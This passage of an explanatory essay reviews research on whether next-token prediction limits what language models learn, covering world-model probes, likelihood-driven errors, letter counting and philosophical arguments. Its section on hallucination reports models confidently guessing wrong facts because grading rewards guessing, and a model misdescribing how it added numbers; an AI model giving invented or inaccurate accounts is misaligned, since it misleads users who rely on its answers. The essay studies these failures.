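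Their own test compares longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a consistent map should accept the same onward routes after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much better map, so the model's errors didn't look like occasional slips.

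The shortest-path model handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns chosen at random, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model did much better, and 74% of its routes were valid even when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

These results became a standard example of a model that performs well without understanding its subject. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. They also "teleported" the taxi by changing its position in the model's activations to an intersection next to its destination. In 200 test cases, the model then chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared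 with 8% when the researchers inserted a random intersection. The map also included streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the model a direction, the correct next intersection became the most active one for 77% of the streets tested.

They trace the model's errors to it losing track of its position on this map. The model represents about 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity that can interfere with one another. When a trip has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then take over, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. The map-drawing test was full of difficult trips, with destinations typically 32 moves from the start, compared with nine in training.

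When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the hardest detours rose from 63% to 72%, so the repair was only partial. Still, the evidence from inside the model is strong enough to reject the earlier conclusion that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map".

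That conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest paths. Only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other met the same 90% standard. On the hardest detours, the models almost never reached the destination. Both did track its general direction, which seems to be enough to find good routes when there are no detours.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

According to Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r:

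F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true values for our own solar system, but it predicted the rest badly.

The researchers repeated this with thousands of solar systems and used software to find the formula that best described the model's predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none resembled Newton's law of gravity. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The test was fair, because a simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

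However, a model can predict orbits without calculating forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, before Newton explained them, and anyone who can fit the right ellipse can predict where a planet will go. Training a model on positions does not push it toward Newton's method.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the set-up determine which method a transformer learns. The earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the model learned only an imprecise map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that the model learned to tolerate its own small errors.

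They then varied how many earlier positions the model could use. The table shows the R² of simple probes that predicted two kinds of quantity from the model's activations. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Positions the model could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The model represented the orbit as Kepler did when it was given a long history, and forces as Newton did when it was given a short one. These results come from probes, so they don't establish that the model used either quantity. The simulation was also simpler than the original, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass.

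Liu and colleagues call the Keplerian model a "curve-fitter" and the Newtonian one a physicist, but the first label is a little unfair. An ellipse describes the orbit correctly and compactly, although it doesn't describe the forces involved. The Keplerian model, which had access to more positions, also made better predictions.

A model that can state a law won't necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few values of the force on it, without saying what the values represented, and had them predict the rest. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, but most of their predictions were poor.

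### What decides whether a model learns the rule

The training data seems to matter most. Shortest paths include no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, while random walks approach the same intersections in many different ways. The training data also had about 30 times as many random walks as shortest paths, but quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on altered street lengths had more than ten times as many trips as the shortest-path model and its map was about as poor.

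The Othello models show a similar pattern. In the tests that Vafa and colleagues designed for the taxi models, the Othello model trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games show less of what the rules allow. But there were only about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones, so the amount of training data may explain much of the difference here.

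A model is also less likely to learn a rule if something simpler already predicts the next token well, as an ellipse does for an orbit. Developers can change what a model learns by changing the training objective. Using a probe, Beckmann and colleagues could recover 95% of the streets from a taxi model that had also learned to predict its own next internal state, compared with 82% from a similar model trained only on next tokens. A larger model isn't always better. One of the smaller random-walk models lost its place a third as often as the largest.

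Rules and shortcuts can also exist in the same model. Beckmann and colleagues followed one taxi model through training and found that it first learned to group intersections that allowed the same turns. The grouping largely remained after the model learned to tell individual intersections apart, and it was useful because a model that confuses two intersections with the same allowed turns will still make a legal turn next. The taxi model shows that a model can group positions this way and still have an accurate map, whereas Vafa and colleagues had treated this kind of grouping in Othello as a sign that models relied on legal moves and not on the board.

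### How far the findings reach

Most of the detailed findings come from small models or from single behaviours in larger models. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and the largest taxi model has 1.5 billion weights. Researchers also choose games and street maps because they know the correct state at every step, which they don't know for most of what people ask a chatbot.

The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to everyday use, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they think that even in those they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. These cases show that a language model can plan a rhyme or reason in two steps, but not how often it does.

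These findings can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone, because Claude 3.5 Haiku has also been through post-training. The line-break mechanism is the most likely to have come from pretraining, because text with fixed line widths is common in pretraining data. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can learn the task.

The negative results don't extend easily to large models either. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. Another test checked whether it accepted the same further statements after different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on that test, which the researchers took as evidence that it had no coherent model of the seating.

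The taxi model is a reason for caution about that conclusion, because it often failed the equivalent test even though its internal map was correct. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 failures, and in every one the model had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. Researchers would have to look at GPT-4's activations to find out whether it represented the seating correctly, but OpenAI has not released the weights.

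## Mistakes that the training objective predicts

The taxi and planet models show that a training objective doesn't determine which mechanism a model learns, but knowing the objective can still help predict where a model will go wrong. A model trained mostly to predict ordinary text will probably produce ordinary text more reliably than strange text, even in tasks where how ordinary the text is shouldn't matter.

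McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Embers of Autoregression*. "Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it. They argue that one good way to understand a system is to ask what problem it developed to solve, as biologists do with animals. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, birds that live on seeds they have stored, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds.

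The researchers predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common on the internet. They also expected the likelihood of the input to have an effect, but a smaller one.

### Ciphers, lists and acronyms

McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. They had GPT-4 decode ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and jumbled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding rule is the same for both, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of the jumbled ones.

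The table shows this result and five others for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in June 2023.

| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Jumbled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Jumbled words: 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Jumbled words: 2% |
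| Make a word from one letter of each word in a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |

GPT-4 may do worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order because that order is mentioned less often, rather than because it is harder. Web pages mention alphabetical order roughly 150 times as often as its reverse. They mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both (82% and 80%).

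GPT-4 also decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three (the cipher Julius Caesar used), but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three could also decode a shift of two, so GPT-4 probably hadn't learned a general rule for shifting letters. Claude 3, which the researchers tested later, handled some rare shifts well, although it too was unusually good at a shift of 13.

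Counting shows a similar effect. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" for a list of 29. The number 29 appears much less often in text than 30. When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten.

### Why a likely answer wins

McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

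P(input | output) × P(output)

In a decoding task, the first term is how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second is how likely it is in general. A system with a perfect model of the cipher would give every wrong sentence a first term of zero, so the second term couldn't change its answer. If that model is slightly uncertain, the second term can determine which of two close candidates the system picks.

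One test sentence asks whether people are building "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". If a model rates "owl" as a ten times better match for the code, but "own" as a thousand times more likely at the end of that sentence, "own" wins by 100 to 1. GPT-4 did write "own", and in another sentence it changed "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others". When the cipher used a shift of ten, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

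The researchers don't claim that a model calculates these two terms separately, only that its errors look like those of a system that weighs both. They also didn't test people, who process likely sentences more easily too. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), adds that any system that models the statistics of text would probably favour likely answers. The results fit the next-word account but don't show that predicting one word at a time causes the errors.

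They also say they are claiming that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them. GPT-4 did much better on the ciphers when they had it work step by step, though likely answers and common shifts were still easier. In informal trials, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code also did much better on their tasks.

### What a reasoning model changed

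OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early test of how long these weaknesses would last. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in hidden text before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks. It scored 99.9% on the second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%.

o1's accuracy on the rot-13 sentences still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. In all four tasks that varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 tended to write more hidden tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more of them on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

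On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list alphabetically much more reliably than in reverse. With less likely sentences, it also did better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12.

The training objective helps to predict which tasks a model will do worse on than others, but not how good the model can become. Language models exceeded the 2023 scores on acronyms within about a year, yet the scores were still a good guide to which tasks would produce most of o1's errors. The objective is also only one influence on a finished model, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis has to include every kind of training the model has had.

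The o1 scores are also outdated as a measure of ability. If newer models make almost no mistakes on these tasks, researchers will need harder tasks to test whether the pattern remains.

### Miscounted letters

The usual explanation for miscounted letters, which Barolo gives for "strawberry", is that models receive tokens instead of letters, though people often cite these mistakes as proof that a chatbot only predicts words. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that GPT-4o has to have learned how "str", "raw" and "berry" are spelled to count the r's. Using tokens is a design choice separate from the training objective. A model that received and predicted single letters would still be predicting what comes next, but its input would include all three r's.

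Tokenization doesn't fully explain mistakes in counting letters. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, it got 99.9% right, so it evidently had the information it needed to count their letters.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on questions about the letters in English words. GPT-4o was the best at counting a given letter, getting 89% right. The number of tokens in a word was almost unrelated to whether the models counted correctly (an average correlation of −0.05). The models were correct less often when the word was longer (−0.21) and when the letter appeared more often (−0.31). *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a word's length mattered much more than its number of tokens in tasks with spelling constraints.

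Tokens mattered more when Uzan and Pinter asked models where a letter appears in a word. The models made more errors when the letter was inside a long token. All seven models use tokens, so comparing words with few and many tokens can't show how well a model without tokens would count letters.

The objective may also play a part. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied small open models that had to give a letter count immediately. The models did little better than guessing among one, two and three, but simple probes could read the letter counts from their early and middle layers. The last layers lowered the probability of the right number in favour of a wrong but more likely one, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". This resembles the preference for likely answers that McCoy and colleagues found.

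But models sometimes do better with less familiar material. According to *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), they counted rare letters 3–14% more accurately than common ones, perhaps because common letters carry more linguistic information, which interferes with counting.

Post-training can largely fix the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, also reads tokens and writes them one after another, but it reliably counts letters by writing them out one at a time and checking each.

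### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Predicting text well can lead directly to this kind of error. Suppose a base model has to continue "Adam Kalai was born on" and has learned nothing about the date. It gets the lowest expected loss, about 8.5 bits, by giving each of the 365 days an equal probability. Giving much probability to "I don't know" would increase the loss, because writers almost never put that after "was born on". If the program then draws a date at random from these probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

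Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. They use a language model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then imagine testing it on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. The share it gets wrong is its misclassification rate, and

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

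The error rate is how often the model writes something false. V is the number of plausible statements that are true, and E is the number that are false. For birthdays, V/E is small because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and it is usually small after pretraining. If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, its misclassification rate is about one half, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong, even if the training text contained no mistakes.

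For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the expected error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others never appear. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 knew the birthdays of 99% of the public figures that web pages mentioned most, but only 23% of those they mentioned least.

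The proof applies to any system that closely matches the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. The proof doesn't show that finished chatbots must invent things, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid doing so by saying "I don't know" to everything else. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives an earlier proof, notes that developers use post-training to reduce invention, even though this makes the model's probabilities less accurate.

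Kalai and colleagues think models still make things up after post-training because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a 30% chance of being right, it can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

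"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a correct answer earns one point and the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −6.

The proof about pretraining is stronger than this argument about grading. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary tests reward guessing, but they don't show how much of what any particular chatbot makes up is due to those tests.

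### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which launched in November 2025 with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

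The company's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model gets right. It is the share of the rest to which the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models set to maximum reasoning. Astra was only modestly more accurate, so most of the improvement came from guessing less often.

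In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so newer results aren't strictly comparable with older ones. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Google models have the lowest rate, at 4%: Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a model knows much, and a model that refused every question would score 0%.

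Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. When it can't answer correctly, it guesses far more often than the two Gemini models do.

A person who knows only that chatbots predict the next word has good reason to expect them to make up some answers, especially about obscure facts. But that person can't tell how often a chatbot will do this, because a model that guesses 4% of the time when it doesn't know the answer and one that guesses 92% of the time both predict the next word.

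## Does "it only predicts the next word" show that a model cannot think?

People who say that a chatbot only predicts the next word often want to show that it doesn't think, not just that it sometimes makes up facts such as birthdays. For example, in the Atlantic article that Piper attacks in The Argument, Harper writes that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they write "not by thinking" but by guessing words.

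Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A language model only predicts tokens.
2. Nothing that only predicts tokens can reason or understand.
3. So a language model can't reason or understand.

The conclusion follows if "only predicts tokens" means the same thing in both premises. But people use the phrase to describe the training objective, the form of the output or the learned mechanism, and how plausible each premise is depends on which they mean.

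| What "only predicts tokens" means | Is it true of chatbots? | Would it rule out reasoning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers trained the system only to predict tokens | No, though it is true of base models | Only if nothing can learn to reason by learning to predict |
| The system produces one token at a time | Yes, with few exceptions | No, since a person sending a telegram also produces one letter at a time |
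| Inside, the system only keeps track of which words tend to follow which | Doubtful, given what researchers have found inside models | Probably |

None of these meanings makes both premises clearly true. The argument sounds convincing because a listener can switch meanings between premises, thinking of the chatbot's output when accepting that it only predicts tokens, then picturing a table of word counts when accepting that such a thing couldn't reason.

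If a model contained only word counts, that would be a strong reason to deny that it reasons. But showing this would require evidence from inside the model. Othello-GPT represents the board internally, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance, which is evidence that both models use more than word counts, at least for those tasks.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that training a model to predict tokens in varied text gives it different kinds of problems to solve. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is a problem in arithmetic, and completing the syllogism about Socrates that begins "All men are mortal" is a problem in logic. A model may fail to learn to solve these problems, but the training objective doesn't prevent it from learning.

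### Describing the same thing at another level

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a mistake they see throughout this debate, which they call the "Redescription Fallacy". People make it when they conclude that a system lacks some mental ability because its workings can also be described in simpler, lower-level terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

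They accept that an argument of this kind can work if there is evidence that a system of the kind described can't have the ability. Such evidence exists for simple systems. A program that picks each word by looking only at the one before it can't reliably make a verb agree with a subject ten words back, because it has no record of the subject. But it fails because it has too little information, not because it predicts words.

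The fallacy also doesn't mean that people should judge a system only by its behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a good answer to every question a judge might ask. Most philosophers agree that this machine, now usually called Blockhead, would not be intelligent, however well it talked. Because neural networks can memorise enormous amounts of data, Millière and Buckner suggest treating the idea that GPT-4 is something similar as the default hypothesis and looking for evidence against it. They think the evidence does count against it, but they stress that a model's objective, architecture and size are often not enough to settle such questions.

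The piano comparison is limited because we already know that pianos produce harmony and that people think, so we can tell that an argument denying either is wrong. We don't already know whether language models can think. Exposing the fallacy removes one reason for saying that they can't, but we would still need a separate reason to say that they can.

*Deflating Deflationism* argues that a critic who says a model solved a problem by predicting tokens, and so did not reason, must show that the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. Most people accept that thirst and nerve cell activity can both explain why a person reaches for a glass. A critic who treats models differently has to say why. A few philosophers would instead apply the same argument to people, and stop explaining their behaviour by beliefs and desires.

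The critic must also show that the token explanation is the better one. It does assume less, but Grzankowski, Keeling and their co-authors object that it fits any output after the fact, so it can't be used to predict any particular one. They compare it with explaining all human behaviour as matter in motion. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether someone can tell that another person has a false belief. If we say a model passed because it can keep track of what people believe, we should expect it to pass other tests of the same ability, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong.

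They overstate this a little, since McCoy and colleagues used the training objective and facts about which texts are common to predict which tasks GPT-4 would do worse on.

Tests can support or undermine a more specific criticism, that models match surface patterns instead of reasoning. In one old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models have still given that answer when a user changed the riddle so that the mother died. The familiar wording seems to have triggered the usual answer. But people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Nobody concludes from this that people can't reason, so the surgeon riddle doesn't show that models can't. Systematic failure across many new problems would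 be better evidence.

### Why stop at tokens?

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact doesn't explain why the baseball model can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg.

They then ask why anyone who wants to reduce a model to something simpler would stop at tokens. One level further down, a model only does arithmetic on lists of numbers, not words. They are wrong to say that nobody is tempted to describe it this way, since "it's just doing matrix multiplication" is one of the common dismissals that *Deflating Deflationism* discusses. Still, anyone who prefers the level of tokens needs a reason. The obvious reason is that developers adjusted the model's numbers to predict tokens,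 so predicting tokens is its purpose. But developers then adjust the same numbers further so that the model answers questions and gives advice, which by the same reasoning is now its purpose.

They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for play by adding colours and moulds. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has changed the basic formula to suit that use. The three philosophers conclude that Play-Doh became a toy, while WD-40 is still "just a water displacer". A chatbot is like Play-Doh because its developers have optimised it for its new use.

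This is a good argument that a chatbot's function is to answer questions. It is much less useful for deciding whether a chatbot can reason, because a thing's function doesn't determine what it can do. WD-40 will loosen a stiff hinge whatever its makers intended. On this account, a base model would be just a next-token predictor even if it could add perfectly, and Blockhead would be a true question answerer even though it only looks up its answers.

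Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also think the label matters a good deal. They write that if models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could threaten humanity. But a model connected to a computer can delete files by writing the right tokens, whether or not it is more than a predictor.

Their other argument compares the next-word account with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which the biologist George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made popular. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics reply that genes have to work together in a genome. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, which can damage the genome, and biologists can't explain this without following selection on both genes and genomes. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished "replicators", the units that organisms copy and pass on, from "interactors",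 the units that deal with the world and so determine which replicators succeed.

In the comparison, tokens correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to larger units such as organisms. A model writes a paragraph by choosing one token after another, but that doesn't explain why the paragraph makes sense, which depends on what the model has learned about how tokens fit together over long stretches of text.

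Many defenders of the next-word account could accept all of this. They may already use "statistics" to mean long-range patterns among tokens, and the three philosophers claim only that a model has learned grammatical structure and "possibly" something about meaning. The philosophers also point to a formal similarity between evolution and reinforcement learning, since both make successful responses more common. But later training on checkable tasks resembles evolution much more closely than pretraining does, because pretraining doesn't work by rewarding successful attempts.

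### What evolution selected for

Scott Alexander makes a different comparison with evolution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks the next-word account confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does as a result. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about how the answer will help them have children. A monk can even use a brain that evolved for reproduction to choose celibacy.

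Alexander argues that training a model to predict the next token likewise does not determine what goes on inside it. His evidence is that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks by rotating curves in six dimensions. Predicting a line break is a next-token task, but the mechanism is nothing like a list of which tokens usually come before one.

Alexander admits that the comparison is "slightly off". Evolution gave people their ways of learning, so its counterpart is the company that designs a model and chooses how to train it. The counterpart of next-token prediction is something the brain does during a person's life. The theory of predictive coding holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, Alexander concludes, people are predictors at the same level as language models, though he calls the two kinds of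 prediction a close analogue, not an exact one.

The simpler comparison between evolution and training has other weaknesses. Evolution affects people's arithmetic much less directly than training affects a model's, since people learn 7 + 8 from a teacher, while pretraining directly adjusts the weights that produce each answer. The training objective also affects which mistakes a model makes. GPT-4 failed to decode a message correctly when the right answer was an unlikely sentence, but people don't forget to carry a digit because of pressure to reproduce. And whatever happens in its middle layers, a model always ends by doing what it was trained to do, which is to give each possible token a probability, whereas human arithmetic has no step that corresponds to reproduction.

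Selection for reproduction produced people, who can do sums, and oak trees, which can't. So knowing what a process selected for isn't enough to determine whether its product thinks. We therefore can't conclude that a language model doesn't think just because developers trained it to predict the next word.

It doesn't establish Alexander's further claim that what goes on in both people and models looks like "good, normal thinking". His examples of such thinking include carrying the one. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the one, but it had used a different method.

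### What post-training changes

Piper objects to the premise that chatbots only predict tokens. Piper thinks "stochastic parrot" referred to models with little training beyond pretraining. Products like ChatGPT have also been through post-training, so Piper says Harper's account is false for them, though it has "a kernel of truth".

Piper also asks how a chatbot can produce very surprising text on request if it can only produce the likeliest word. This argument doesn't work, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it. The example does show that working out what is likely can depend on interpreting an instruction, but that is compatible with the next-word account.

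The usual reply to Piper is that post-training changes which tokens a model favours but not what kind of thing it is. One reader commented under the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions". The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had already given a fuller version of this reply in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), using the example of an imaginary politician called Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. After training with raters who prefer neutral language, it writes "a well-known politician". Shanahan argues that the trained model is still a model of human language, only "slightly skewed". It now gives the likely words that raters would also approve of.

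A language model writes tokens with certain probabilities, however developers train it. That is all "predicts tokens" can mean if the phrase has to remain true after any kind of training, and this is no reason to doubt that the model can reason. Someone who knew a novelist extremely well could give a probability for every word the novelist might write next, and this wouldn't show that the novelist doesn't think.

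The phrase "slightly skewed" also describes the Frump example better than it describes later kinds of training, such as the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to work through problems before answering.

Shanahan makes a better point than the reply does, with a thought experiment in which developers train a model from scratch using only human approval. At first the raters would see random tokens, and they would favour the rare fragments that made sense. With an astronomical number of raters and "geological amounts of training time", the model would end up about as capable as one trained in the ordinary way. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that made it. If that is right, knowing that developers trained a model on prediction, or on approval as well, doesn't tell us whether it thinks.

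Piper also concedes more than necessary. Crediting post-training with almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour suggests that a system trained purely to predict wouldn't be intelligent. Yet Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from predicting moves alone. A safer claim is that no training objective settles by itself whether a model can think.

A second argument in the same article avoids this problem because it is about what current systems do. Piper asked Claude to find and install a base model, and it had GPT-2 running within five minutes. Meanwhile, in another window, Claude was changing the code of a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found Piper's screenshot of the error message, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. This doesn't show how the system works, but it is direct evidence that the system can find and correct a mistake, even if it only predicts tokens.

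### The octopus and the parrot

Some critics who deny that language models understand anything don't rely on the training objective. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue from what the training data leaves out. Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, from its meaning, which they define as a relation:

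M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the expressions in a language and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a system with only text can't learn what the expressions mean.

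They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't help. In Bender and Koller's view, its earlier messages made sense only because A gave them meaning.

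The octopus argument depends on the octopus having only text to learn from, not on its learning by prediction. It would know no more about coconuts if it had studied the messages in some other way, such as sorting them by topic. But if it had watched the islands through a camera while learning to predict B's messages, it could have connected the words with the things they refer to. A critic therefore has to dispute what a system can learn from text, because objections about levels of description don't answer this argument.

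Part of the argument is a prediction about how models will behave, and that part has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Claude 3.5 Haiku can add much larger numbers, though it has had training beyond pretraining.

Their claim about reference is harder to test. One reply is that text preserves some of the world's structure. If words for colours or cities are related in text much as the colours and cities are in reality, a system could learn something like a map from text alone. It would then need only a few known matches between words and things to line the map up with the world. The octopus might find some of these itself, because people send messages about storms during storms. Bender and Koller could answer that this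 would at best connect words with things, and that working out what A wants requires more.

The argument now covers fewer of the systems people use. It applies to systems trained only to predict strings, and Bender and Koller allow that these might become components of something that understands language. Many current chatbots can also take in pictures, and post-training gives them evidence the octopus lacked about which replies people wanted. Grzankowski, Keeling and their co-authors think it particularly plausible that models learn about human mental states from such training, because it rewards them for anticipating people's preferences. This is plausible but unproven.

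The phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means involving chance, comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber rightly distinguish calling a model a stochastic parrot from saying that it predicts the next word, though people often treat the two as equivalent. Parrots copy sounds and don't predict words, and a system that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to what they mean.

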